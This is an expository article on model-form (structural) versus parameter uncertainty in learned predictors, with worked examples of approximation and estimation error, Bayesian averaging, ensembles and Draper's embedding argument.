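# Model-form uncertainty and parameter uncertainty in learned predictors

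## What a learned predictor assumes and what it estimates

A learned predictor is a rule that a computer works out from past examples and applies to new cases. For example, it might estimate a house's price from its size. Somebody first chooses a family of possible rules, such as all straight lines, or all the functions that one neural network design can compute. A fitting procedure then uses the examples to pick one member of that family. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about which member of the chosen family is best, given a finite number of examples. Model-form uncertainty, or structural uncertainty, is doubt about which family to use and whether the chosen one contains a good enough rule.

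### A straight line through a curve

Suppose that y equals x² plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the values of x are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An analyst who does not know this fits a straight line, choosing the intercept and slope that minimize the average squared error. The standard error of the slope is about 0.05 with 100 data points and about 0.005 with 10,000. As the data increase, the fitted line approaches y = x − 1/6. This line predicts 0.33 at x = 0.5, where the curve's value is 0.25, and 0.83 at x = 1, where the curve's value is 1. More data make the estimates of the slope and intercept more precise, but they do not remove these errors, which come from assuming a straight line.

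With 10,000 points, the height of the fitted line at x = 1 is uncertain by only about 0.003, but the true curve is 0.167 higher, about sixty times that uncertainty. An analyst who reported only the uncertainty in the intercept and slope would give a wrong answer with a very small error bar. The gap grows quickly outside the range of the data. At x = 2, the line gives 1.83 and the curve gives 4.

The training data are the examples that the analyst uses to fit the predictor. The model class, often called the "hypothesis space" in machine learning, is the set of all predictors that the method could return, whatever the data. For a straight-line fit, it is all straight lines. The parameters are the adjustable numbers that pick out one member of the class, such as the intercept and slope of a line or the weights of a neural network. A loss is a score for how bad one prediction was, such as the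 squared difference between prediction and outcome.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the standard account of fitting. The procedure returns the member of the class $\mathcal{H}$ with the lowest average loss on the $N$ training examples,

$$\hat h = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(h(x_i), y_i),$$

but what the analyst wants is the member $h^*$ with the lowest expected loss over all the cases that could come up. This $h^*$ is the best-in-class predictor. In the example it is the line y = x − 1/6, and $\hat h$ is whatever line the sample happened to give.

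The average loss on the training data tends to underestimate the expected loss of $\hat h$, because the procedure chose $\hat h$ to make that average small. Analysts therefore estimate the expected loss using the average loss on held-out data, which is not used in fitting. This estimate alone does not show how much of the loss comes from a poor family and how much from a poor choice within the family.

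Some of the loss comes from scatter in the data rather than from the model form or the parameters. Even someone who knew that y follows x² would typically miss by about 0.1. This irreducible noise is also called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model class could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a person who speaks no Swahili, who may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, which is epistemic, but not the aleatoric uncertainty about the coin.

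A model class is misspecified when it does not contain the process that generated the data. For example, a straight line cannot represent x². Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that the gap between the truth and the best predictor in a misspecified class persists even with infinite data and perfectly stable training. Only a larger class or revised assumptions can narrow it.

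Besides the shape of the curve, many methods assume that outcomes scatter around the prediction in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) pattern. *A View on Model Misspecification in Uncertainty Quantification* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2023) gives an example of how this assumption can lead to a bad prediction. A road splits in two, and good drivers go left or right. A driving model that allows only one bell-shaped spread of outcomes predicts the average of the two, and the car heads between the lanes.

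### Posteriors and ensembles

Least squares returns a single line, while other methods return a set of lines whose spread can represent uncertainty about the parameters.

The Bayesian method is the older of these, and a coin shows how it works. Say that a coin is one of three types, landing heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. Before any tosses an observer gives each type a probability of one third, and these starting probabilities are the prior. Ten tosses bring seven heads. For each type the observer works out the likelihood, the probability that a coin of that type would produce this exact run of tosses: about 0.00008, 0.00098 and 0.00222. By Bayes' rule the observer then multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. That gives 2%, 30% and 68%, and these new probabilities are the posterior. In symbols, for parameters θ and data D,

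$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}.$$

To predict the next toss, the observer does not pick the likeliest type and forget the others. The observer averages the three forecasts, weighting each by its posterior probability, and arrives at a 63% chance of heads. This average is the predictive distribution. For an outcome y at input x it is

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

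The same steps work for the straight line, with every pair of intercept and slope in place of the three coins. For a neural network, nobody can compute the sum exactly, so practitioners approximate the posterior, for example by drawing samples from it or fitting a simpler distribution to it.

Averaging forecasts over parameter values hides uncertainty about the parameters. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that an observer who is certain a coin is fair and one who has no idea of its bias both give heads a predictive probability of one half. To tell them apart, one has to look at how far the forecasts under different parameter values disagree before they are averaged.

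The posterior also covers only the candidates that the observer wrote down. Suppose the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. All three candidate types treat the tosses as independent. After a few hundred tosses, nearly the whole posterior sits on the 50% coin. The observer then has almost no parameter uncertainty but still gives even odds on the next toss, even though it can be predicted with certainty from the previous one.

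A deep ensemble consists of several neural networks of one design, each trained from a different random start, so that each ends up as a somewhat different predictor. The networks' pooled forecast serves as the prediction, and their disagreement serves as a measure of doubt. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, treat posteriors and ensembles as two ways to get a distribution over predictors, each of which gives probabilities for the outcomes. Kato and colleagues stress that an ensemble's members all come from one model class, so their disagreement leaves out misspecification. The coin observer has the same limit. If ten analysts each fitted a straight line to their own 10,000 points from the curve above, they would agree almost perfectly, and all ten would miss at x = 1 by nearly the same amount.

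### The single best structure

Statisticians have long worried that a model's chosen form is wrong. According to the SAS blog post *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025), the statistician George Box wrote in 1976 that "all models are wrong". He advised looking for an economical description of nature, since no amount of elaboration would produce a correct one, and continuing to test it against data.

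Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, argued that error bars should reflect doubt about a model's form. Draper wrote a model as a pair, M = (S, θ). S is the set of structural assumptions, such as the distribution of the errors or the way observations depend on one another over time. θ is the set of parameters, whose meaning depends on the choice of S. In a straight-line model, S includes the assumption that y changes by the same amount for every unit of x, and θ is the intercept and slope. Draper adds that one can often write the same model in this notation in more than one way, so the boundary between S and θ is partly a choice of notation.

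Draper criticized analysts for routinely acknowledging uncertainty about θ once they have chosen S, but much less often acknowledging uncertainty about S itself. They search the data for a single best structure, S*, and then proceed as if they knew it to be correct, although they would not have needed to search if they had known S. In Bayesian terms, they put all their prior probability on S*, so no data can raise the probability of any other structure above zero. Draper argues that this usually makes uncertainty bands too narrow, and illustrates the problem with forecasts of the price of oil and the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

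Draper also reports a 1991 simulation by Adams in which searching for a model was enough to make unrelated variables look predictive. Adams generated data sets of 10 to 70 observations, with 5 to 30 candidate predictors, none of which had any connection with the outcome. Adams then ran 114 model-building strategies on them, combining common steps such as dropping outliers, transforming variables and keeping only the predictors that seemed to matter. The usual test of fit gives a p-value, the probability of a fit at least this good if no predictor is related to the outcome, and on such data it should have averaged 0.5. Every strategy that selected variables by either of two standard procedures gave an average below 0.01, and the most opportunistic strategies averaged well below 0.001. The p-values were too low because the test treated the final structure as given and didn't account for the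 search.

Held-out data help with this, but Draper considered them only a partial solution. Uncertainty about the model's structure usually remains after the check, and it is greatest with small samples, which may have too few observations to split.

The habit persists beyond the small regressions that Draper had in mind. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, defines misspecification and then leaves it out of the remaining chapters by assuming that the model class always includes the truth. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the usual treatment ignores uncertainty about the model class. They argue that accounting for it would mean spreading one's doubt over a collection of possible classes, which they think infeasible in practice, and that nobody could conclude anything from data without some assumptions. Their argument is a fair reason for making assumptions but a weaker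 one for leaving them out of the stated uncertainty. Kato and colleagues conclude that one can trust an estimate of epistemic uncertainty that omits misspecification only when the model class is correctly specified.

Engineers have been less inclined to ignore model-form uncertainty, perhaps because they can often compare a simulation with a physical test. In *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, Roy and Oberkampf (2011) list "model form" as a separate source of uncertainty, alongside uncertain inputs and numerical error. They use it to cover everything that follows from the assumptions, abstractions and mathematical formulations behind a simulation. *Embedding Model-form Uncertainty in Probabilistic Calibration of Digital Twins for Bridges* (2026) applies the term to computer models of heat in bridges, where the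 main suspected source is how the equations represent heat exchange at the boundaries. A related term, model discrepancy, refers to the difference between a model and the real system. According to the US National Academies' *Glossary of Terms Related to Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification*, this difference is sometimes the dominant source of uncertainty in a prediction.

"Model uncertainty", without "form", has more than one meaning. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use it for uncertainty about the model class, while other authors whom Kato and colleagues cite use it for uncertainty about the parameters. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call parameter uncertainty "approximation uncertainty", which can also cause confusion because "approximation error" in learning theory comes from the choice of model class.

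### Three questions

Model-form uncertainty and parameter uncertainty may not differ in kind. If an analyst added a curvature term to the straight line, uncertainty about the form would become uncertainty about the value of one more parameter. Researchers also disagree about the broader terms. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, describe many competing definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and report that some researchers doubt the distinction is meaningful while others defend it.

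Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that model-form uncertainty nearly disappears for very flexible model classes, such as deep neural networks, because the best predictor in the class is very close to the truth. Parameter uncertainty stays high, especially where data are sparse. Kato and colleagues are less convinced, because the theorem behind this claim shows that a large enough network can represent any function, but not that training will find that function. The required network may also be impractically large.

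In the example, a plot of the errors would reveal that the form is wrong, since the line runs too high in the middle and too low at both ends. But an analyst whose data stop at x = 1 can't check the errors at x = 2.

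## How prediction error divides into a model-form part and an estimation part

One can write the expected loss of a fitted predictor as a sum, with one term for the choice of model class and another for the finite sample. Let $R(h)$ stand for the expected loss of a predictor $h$ over all the cases that could come up. Let $h_0$ be the best predictor of any kind, the one that somebody who knew the true process would use. As before, $h^*$ is the best-in-class predictor and $\hat h$ is the predictor that the fitting procedure returns. Then

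$$R(\hat h) = \underbrace{R(h_0)}_{\text{irreducible noise}} + \underbrace{R(h^*) - R(h_0)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h) - R(h^*)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

The extra terms on the right-hand side cancel, so the equation holds for any loss and any model class. Neither difference can be negative, because no predictor does better than $h_0$ and no member of the class, including $\hat h$, does better than $h^*$.

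Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, trace this split to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in the 1970s. They also describe a later refinement by Bottou and Bousquet, who noticed that training often stops before it reaches the class member with the lowest training loss. The resulting extra loss is the optimisation error. Estimation error includes it here, because estimation error is everything that $\hat h$ loses relative to $h^*$.

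Which error is irreducible depends on the information the predictor receives. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) applies the same formula to neural networks that estimate the parameters of a distribution from a batch of observations. The noise term is then the error that even an ideal estimator makes with a batch of that size. A larger batch would lower this error, but more training examples would not.

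### The terms for squared error

Suppose that $y = h_0(x) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero at every $x$ and has variance $\sigma^2$. A predictor $h$ misses a new outcome by

$$y - h(x) = \varepsilon + \big(h_0(x) - h(x)\big).$$

Squaring this gives $\varepsilon^2$, the squared gap between the two curves, and a cross term that averages to zero because $\varepsilon$ does. So

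$$R(h) = \sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(h_0(x) - h(x))^2\big].$$

The approximation error is therefore the average squared gap between the best-in-class predictor and the true curve. It does not depend on the sample.

For straight lines, polynomials of a fixed degree, and other classes whose predictions are weighted sums of fixed functions, the estimation error is also an average squared gap, between $\hat h$ and $h^*$. This holds because the errors of $h^*$ are uncorrelated with every function in the class. If they were correlated with one, adding a small multiple of that function to $h^*$ would lower the loss, and $h^*$ would not be the best predictor in the class.

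Estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ in the simple case where a model divides the inputs into $d$ equally common groups and predicts each group's average outcome. With $n$ examples, each average is estimated from about $n/d$ of them, so its variance is about $\sigma^2 d/n$. Each of the $d$ parameters therefore adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected loss.

The same rule holds for least squares with $d$ parameters when the class contains the truth and $n$ is much larger than $d$. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, shows that the exact estimation error for Gaussian inputs is $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$. With 100 parameters and 200 examples, this is about $1.01\sigma^2$, about twice what the rule gives. Mourtada also proves that no other method has a smaller worst-case estimation error over all possible true coefficients.

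When the class is wrong, the estimation error still shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but it is usually larger. Its leading term in Mourtada's analysis is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y - h^*(x))^2\, w(x)\big],$$

where $w(x)$ measures how strongly a data point at $x$ can pull on the fit, and averages $d$. The squared miss $(y - h^*(x))^2$ now contains misfit as well as noise. If it were pure noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expression would reduce to $\sigma^2 d/n$.

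Misfit adds to the estimation error because the inputs are random. A sample that happens to have many points near one end of a curve tilts the fitted line toward that end, even if the outcomes contain no noise. *Random design analysis of ridge regression* (2011) confirms that the effect disappears if the input values are fixed in advance and the analyst predicts only at those values.

### A straight line through a sine curve

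White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, give a small example of a wrong model class. The outcomes follow $y = \sin(x)$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4, but the analyst assumes a straight line with the same noise. Suppose also that $x$ is uniformly distributed between $-\pi$ and $\pi$.

The best line passes through the origin by symmetry, and its slope is

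$$b = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \sin x]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]} = \frac{1}{\pi^2/3} \approx 0.304.$$

The average of $\sin^2 x$ is 0.5, and the line accounts for $1/(\pi^2/3) \approx 0.304$ of it. That leaves an approximation error of about 0.196, which is more than the noise variance of 0.16. At $x = \pi/2$ the line gives 0.48 where the curve is at 1, and at $x = \pi$ it gives 0.95 where the curve is at 0.

For the estimation error, the weight is $w(x) = 1 + 3x^2/\pi^2$. The noise contributes $0.16 \times 2 = 0.32$, and the misfit contributes another 0.45, so the estimation error is about $0.77/n$. With 250 examples it is 0.003, and the whole sum is

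$$0.160 + 0.196 + 0.003 = 0.359.$$

Raising the sample from 250 to 25,000 would lower this loss by less than 1%.

A Bayesian analyst who knows the noise level and has no strong prior opinion calculates a much smaller uncertainty. The spread of the posterior that Mourtada derives for this kind of model depends on the inputs, the prior and the assumed noise, but not on the outcomes, so misfit cannot widen it. Averaged over $x$, the posterior variance of the line's height is about $0.32/250 \approx 0.0013$, a standard deviation of 0.036. The typical distance between the fitted line and the true curve is $\sqrt{0.196 + 0.003} \approx 0.446$, about 12 times as large. White and colleagues ran the example themselves with 15, 50 and 250 points and show the posterior narrowing around the wrong line.

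An analyst who did not know the noise level and estimated it from the scatter around the line would get a variance of about 0.356 instead of the true 0.16, because the misfit would count as noise. The bands around the predictions would then be about the right width on average, even though the noise estimate was wrong.

The analyst can also correct the standard error of the slope. *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* (2026) restates a standard result, going back to White in 1980, that a formula based on the squared residuals gives the right large-sample variance around the best line even when the linear model is wrong. In the example with 250 points, the correction raises the standard error from about 0.014 to about 0.022. The corrected figure correctly measures how precisely the data determine the slope of 0.304, but it still covers only parameter uncertainty.

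A larger class has a much smaller approximation error. The best cubic is about $0.857x - 0.093x^3$, and its approximation error is 0.0044. The table below gives the errors for four classes of polynomials, calculated with the $1/n$ formula.

| Model class | Parameters | Approximation error | Estimation error, n = 50 | Estimation error, n = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0.500 | 0.013 | 0.0026 |
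| Straight line | 2 | 0.196 | 0.015 | 0.0031 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.0044 | 0.013 | 0.0027 |
| Fifth degree | 6 | 0.00002 | 0.019 | 0.0038 |

The line has a slightly larger estimation error than the cubic, despite having half as many parameters, because misfit adds so much to it. Noise alone gives the cubic an estimation error of about $0.16 \times 4/n = 0.64/n$, which equals its approximation error near $n = 146$. Including the misfit raises this only to about 150. Below that sample size, the cubic's error comes mainly from having too little data, and above it, mainly from the cubic's inability to match a sine curve exactly.

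A class with more parameters cannot necessarily get closer to the truth. Adding an $x^2$ term to the line would not lower its approximation error, because the sine curve is antisymmetric and a parabola is symmetric. Kato and colleagues point out that replacing a class with one that contains it cannot raise the approximation error, but replacing it with one that doesn't might.

### Bias, variance and randomness in training

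Least squares returns the same line every time it runs on the same data, but the result of training a neural network depends on the random starting weights and the order in which training goes through the examples. Training also usually includes regularization, which is any method that limits how closely the parameters fit the sample, commonly a penalty on large weights. Jiménez and colleagues therefore divide the error into more parts.

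Their division uses the average predictor $\bar h$. For squared error, this is the average of $\hat h$ over every data set of size $n$ that could have come up and over every random choice in training. Write $D$ for the data set and $\gamma$ for the random choices. The expected loss of the fitted predictor is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\hat h)] = \sigma^2 + \underbrace{R(h^*) - \sigma^2}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\bar h) - R(h^*)}_{\text{estimation bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat h(x)]\big)}_{\text{data variance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\hat h(x))\big]}_{\text{procedural variance}}.$$

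Estimation bias is the systematic difference between the average result of training and the best member of the class. Data variance is the variation that comes from which sample was drawn. Procedural variance is the variation that comes from retraining on the same sample with different random choices. These three add up to the expected estimation error. Jiménez and colleagues also list distribution shift, a difference between the cases in training and the cases in use. The formula has no term for distribution shift because it assumes that both sets of cases come from the same distribution.

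| Source of error | What happens as the sample grows |
|---|---|
| Irreducible noise | Stays the same |
| Approximation error | Stays the same |
| Estimation bias | Shrinks if regularization weakens as data accumulate; otherwise part of it can remain |
| Data variance | Shrinks, as $1/n$ in linear classes |
| Procedural variance | Zero for least squares; usually shrinks for neural networks, but need not vanish |
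| Distribution shift | More data from the old distribution do not remove it |

The sine example shows how estimation bias can persist however large the sample. Suppose the analyst minimizes the average squared error plus the square of the slope. As the sample grows, the fitted slope approaches $1/(3.29 + 1) \approx 0.233$ instead of 0.304, which leaves an estimation bias of $(0.304 - 0.233)^2 \times 3.29 \approx 0.017$. If the penalty instead shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, the bias approaches zero.

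Brown and Ali show that bias and variance are not, in general, the same as approximation error and estimation error. Bias in the usual sense is the gap between $\bar h$ and the truth, so it equals approximation error plus estimation bias, which is part of the estimation error. Writers often treat the two pairs of terms as interchangeable. For example, *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an overview of the field, presents variance as the statistician's name for estimation error and bias as the name for approximation error.

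They also show that estimation bias can be negative. Consider "stumps", predictors that have one value below a threshold and another above it. One sample might give a stump with its step at 1.6, and another a stump with its step at 2.1. Their average has three levels, which no single stump can have, and it may follow the truth better than any stump does. In an experiment with decision trees, which make a series of such splits, Brown and Ali found that the bias fell to zero once the trees were more than six splits deep. The approximation error was still above zero, but a negative estimation bias cancelled it. Zero bias therefore does not prove that the class contains the truth. Under squared error, this problem does not arise for classes such as straight lines, in which the average of any two members is also a member.

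Brown and Ali state that the two vocabularies agree exactly for least squares, since the fitted coefficients are right on average. *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* qualifies this claim. When the inputs are random and the linear class is wrong, the fitted coefficients are slightly off on average and become right only in the limit. The correction is small because this estimation bias shrinks faster than the variance.

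For neural networks, Jiménez and colleagues consider estimation bias more important than approximation error, since large networks can represent almost any function. They tested this on a curve that oscillates rapidly at small $x$ and is nearly flat at large $x$. For each sample size they drew 20 data sets and trained 10 networks on each to measure the variance directly. As the sample grew from 100 to 500 examples, the variance fell from 0.041 to 0.013, less than the fivefold drop a $1/n$ rule would give. The mean deviation from the true curve fell from 0.084 to 0.044. At small $x$ the networks remained far from the curve even as their variance shrank. Ensembles of networks measure some of these variance terms but not the bias.

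Jiménez and colleagues group estimation bias with approximation error as "model uncertainty". Under the definitions used here, estimation bias is part of estimation error, because the model class contains a better predictor that the procedure failed to return. A practical argument for their grouping is that disagreement among fitted predictors reveals neither estimation bias nor approximation error.

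### When the more wrong class predicts better

A model class with a larger approximation error can still give better predictions. Suppose that $y = 0.1x$ plus noise of variance 1, where $x$ has mean zero and variance 1. An analyst who always predicts zero has the wrong model, with an approximation error of $0.1^2 = 0.01$. An analyst who estimates the slope has the right model and an estimation error of about $1/n$. The wrong model predicts better until there are about 100 examples. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) uses this kind of result to separate two aims of modelling. Researchers who want to explain a process try to make the bias small, while those who want to predict need a small sum of bias and variance and sometimes do better with a model they know to be false.

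The same thing happens on a larger scale. Let the noise variance be 1, and compare a small class with 10 parameters and an approximation error of 0.01 to a large class with 100 parameters and an approximation error of 0.0001. Their losses above the noise are roughly

$$0.01 + \frac{10}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.0001 + \frac{100}{n}.$$

With 1,000 examples, the two parts of the error sum to 0.020 for the small class and 0.100 for the large one. The small class has a fifth of the error even though its approximation error is a hundred times larger. The sums are equal when $90/n = 0.0099$, at about 9,100 examples. With 100,000 examples, the sum is 0.0101 for the small class and 0.0011 for the large one.

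In general, take a class with approximation error $A_1$ and $d_1$ parameters, and a larger class with a smaller approximation error $A_2$ and $d_2$ parameters. The larger class predicts better once the sample exceeds

$$n_{\text{cross}} = \frac{\sigma^2 (d_2 - d_1)}{A_1 - A_2}.$$

This crossover is different from the point at which model form becomes the main source of error within one class. Ignoring the extra contribution of misfit, the approximation error $A$ exceeds the estimation error $\sigma^2 d/n$ when

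$$\frac{n}{d} > \frac{\sigma^2}{A}.$$

The model-form part of prediction error is larger than the estimation part when the number of examples per parameter exceeds the ratio of the noise variance to the approximation error. More data, less noise and fewer parameters all make this more likely.

For the straight line through the sine curve, the ratio of noise to approximation error is only 0.8, so most of the reducible error comes from model form at any reasonable sample size. For the small class with 10 parameters, the ratio is 100, and model form becomes the larger source of reducible error at 1,000 examples. Between 1,000 and 9,100 examples, most of the small class's reducible error comes from model form, but switching to the large class would still make predictions worse. At 9,100 examples, where the two classes predict equally well, approximation error makes up about 90% of the small class's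 reducible error, while estimation error makes up about 99% of the large class's.

A larger model can also become the better choice before the smaller model's approximation and estimation errors are equal. In the sine example, the fifth-degree polynomial needs only two more parameters than the cubic and removes nearly all of the cubic's approximation error. By the formula, it becomes the better choice at about 73 examples, while the cubic's two errors are equal at 146. The choice depends on how much approximation error the extra parameters remove compared with how much estimation error they add.

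Analysts can rarely do these calculations because $A$ depends on the unknown truth. Kato and colleagues say it is unclear whether the two parts can be estimated at all in real applications. They add that the class with the lowest total uncertainty need not have the lowest total error.

Parameter counts are also a poor guide to estimation error for neural networks. Brown and Ali note that the trade-off in which a larger class has less bias and more variance is not always simple for networks with more parameters than the data seem to require. In some experiments, bias and variance both fell as the networks became wider. The decomposition still holds in these cases, but $\sigma^2 d/n$ no longer describes the estimation term.

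Developers of language models fit the terms to measurements. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) divides the loss in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) into the unpredictability of natural text, a term set by the number of parameters, and a term for training on finite data in a single pass. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) does the same for models that refine a whole passage over several steps. Its model-form term is $A/N^\alpha$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, and its estimation term is $B/D^\beta$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. The estimation term therefore does not depend on the number of parameters.

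Training compute here is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so with a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. The model-form term then falls by about $\alpha$%, and the estimation term rises by about $\beta$%. At the best division of the budget these changes cancel, so the ratio of model-form error to estimation error is $\beta/\alpha$. When the exponents are similar, the errors are about equal, so a developer who divides the budget well should not expect either to be negligible. The 2025 paper's fitted values suggest using 2.2 to 6.7 times as much training data as the 2022 paper's rule, with a correspondingly smaller model.

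### The distribution behind the formulas

Every expected loss in this section is an average over the distribution the data came from. The approximation error depends on the model class, the true process and the input distribution, so it can change when the input distribution changes.

Suppose that $x$ in the sine example ranged only from −1 to 1, where the sine curve is nearly straight. The best line has a slope of 0.904 and an approximation error of about 0.0006, over 300 times smaller than on the full range. With 250 examples, the estimation error is about 0.0013, more than twice the approximation error, and the two become equal only at about 560 examples. The model class and the true process are unchanged, but the main difficulty now seems to be a shortage of data.

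For inputs between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, this line's average squared distance from the curve is about 1.38, compared with 0.5 for predicting zero everywhere.

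## Whether the two kinds of uncertainty differ in kind

Some statisticians argue that model-form uncertainty is just parameter uncertainty, as the earlier example of adding a curvature term to a straight line suggests.

### The embedding argument

The argument for this view has four premises:

1. A structure S and a set of parameter values θ together fix a probability distribution for the data.
2. An analyst can label the structures in any collection, using 1, 2, 3 and so on for a short list, or a continuous number α if the structures change smoothly into one another.
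3. The pair (α, θ) then picks out one member of a single larger class, which is all that a parameter does.
4. Bayes' rule treats α exactly as it treats θ, multiplying a prior by a likelihood.

Doubt about the structure is therefore doubt about the value of α. If the class is large enough, all model-form uncertainty becomes parameter uncertainty. The statistician John Pratt, commenting on Draper's 1995 paper, wrote that the two differ "only in analytical form, not in kind or principle", and Draper agreed.

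Draper's best example, which comes from a 1962 paper by Box and Tiao, concerns Charles Darwin's measurements of the heights of paired plants, one cross-fertilized and one self-fertilized. Ronald Fisher had analysed the height differences in 1935 by assuming that they scatter around their average in a Gaussian pattern. Box and Tiao replaced this assumption with a family of symmetric distributions,

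$$p(e \mid \alpha) \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,|e|^{2/(1+\alpha)}\right),$$

where e is the deviation from the average, divided by a scale σ. Setting α = 0 gives the Gaussian. Setting α = 1 gives the double exponential, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and as α approaches −1 the distribution becomes flat. Fisher's analysis amounts to putting all the prior probability on α = 0. Box and Tiao spread it over a range of values and averaged over the result, just as they averaged over σ. Draper calls this continuous model expansion.

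A list of separate structures can also be a list of values of one parameter. In the discussion printed with Draper's paper, David Spiegelhalter analysed Darwin's data under six bell-shaped distributions with tails of different weights, giving each a prior probability of one sixth. The Gaussian's probability fell to 6%, while that of a heavier-tailed distribution rose to 29%. All six are t-distributions and differ only in one parameter, the degrees of freedom.

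Draper also compares structural choices to the standard deviation σ. Before William Gosset introduced the t-distribution in the early 1900s, analysts estimated σ from their data and proceeded as if they knew it. Gosset's method allows for the uncertainty in σ, which makes a 95% interval for the average about 42% wider when there are five observations. Statisticians now regard σ as an ordinary parameter, and Draper expected that they would eventually treat structural choices the same way.

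*Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) gives a general definition, in which a model with an extra parameter λ is an expansion of a base model if fixing λ at some value recovers the base model. For example, adding an input variable to a regression expands it, because setting the new coefficient to zero restores the original. *Model Structural Inference using Local Dynamic Operators* (2018) uses the same idea in simulations of physical systems, writing the equations of motion as a weighted sum of simple functions so that rival equations become different sets of weights.

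Alan Gelfand and Bani Mallick objected that the parameters θ have no meaning until somebody has chosen the structure S. For example, logistic and probit regression use slightly different curves to turn a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. On the same data, a logistic coefficient is typically about 1.7 times the probit one, so averaging the two would be meaningless. Draper accepted this, but replied that a future outcome means the same thing under every structure. The objection therefore matters for interpreting coefficients but not for averaging predictions.

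### How many parameters the largest class needs

Draper's own paper contains a more serious difficulty. Ten yes-or-no observations can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. The class of all joint distributions over these sequences contains every possible structure for such data, but it has 1,023 dimensions, one fewer than the number of sequences because the probabilities must add up to 1. Assuming independent tosses of a coin with a fixed bias reduces the 1,023 dimensions to one.

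The table shows what happens when an analyst puts a flat prior on the free parameters of four model classes and then observes nine heads in a row.

| Model class for ten tosses | Free numbers | Probability that the tenth toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tosses with one unknown bias | 1 | 0.91 |
| Each toss depends only on the previous one | 3 | 0.90 |
| Any distribution in which order does not matter | 10 | 0.91 |
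| Every joint distribution | 1,023 | 0.50 |

In the largest class, the forecast is 0.50 whatever the first nine tosses were. The flat prior gives all 1,024 sequences the same average probability, so the two sequences that begin with the observed nine tosses are equally likely. For a single run of ten tosses, this prior gives the same forecasts as certainty that the coin is fair. Longer runs don't help, because the number of dimensions roughly doubles with each new toss. Draper concludes that one cannot rely on the data to outweigh the prior when the uncertainty is about structure.

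David Madigan replied that his group had obtained good results with diffuse priors over entire model spaces. Draper suspected this was because those spaces were finite-dimensional, and cited a 1986 example by Diaconis and Freedman. In that example, with a prior over an infinite-dimensional set of error distributions, the estimate of a simple average never settles on the true value, no matter how much data is collected.

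This does not refute the embedding argument's premises, since the 1,023 numbers are parameters. But calling structural uncertainty "parameter uncertainty" does not make it shrink with data the way uncertainty in a slope does.

### Structures with zero prior probability

Since a diffuse prior over every structure fails, Draper accepts that an analyst must give most structures a prior probability of zero, which no data can raise. Box and Tiao's family, for example, contains only symmetric distributions, so if the height differences were skewed, the posterior for α would not reveal it, however many plants were measured. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) notes that models a researcher never considers contribute nothing to the averaged result. *Embedding Model-form Uncertainty in Probabilistic Calibration of Digital Twins for Bridges* represents errors in the heat equations by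 giving some parameters a random spread, and it acknowledges that the spread cannot account for deficiencies this representation leaves out.

Expanding the class therefore still leaves some possibilities outside it. Zero prior probability separates what is inside the class from what is outside it, but does not by itself separate structures from parameters. For example, a slope is an ordinary parameter, yet an analyst whose prior rules out negative slopes will never find one.

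### What unlimited data would settle

With unlimited data, parameter uncertainty should vanish while the gap between the best predictor in the class and the truth should remain, which gives another way to tell the two apart. Haußmann and colleagues classify sources of error in this way, calling the variation due to the sample and to training "statistical" and the bias of a misspecified class "systematic".

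The test works for a straight line fitted to a sine curve, but some doubts about structure also vanish with unlimited data. If an analyst is unsure whether a line or a cubic is better, the posterior will settle on the cubic given enough data. Berk proved in 1966 that, under broad conditions, the posterior concentrates on the closest candidate even if none is true. *A general framework for probabilistic model uncertainty* (2024) bases a method on this idea, treating doubt about which model is true as a result of missing observations. The method simulates the missing data many times, selects the best model each time, and counts how often each model is selected. In the sine example, the remaining doubt is whether the cubic is good enough, and its approximation error of 0.0044 does not shrink with more data.

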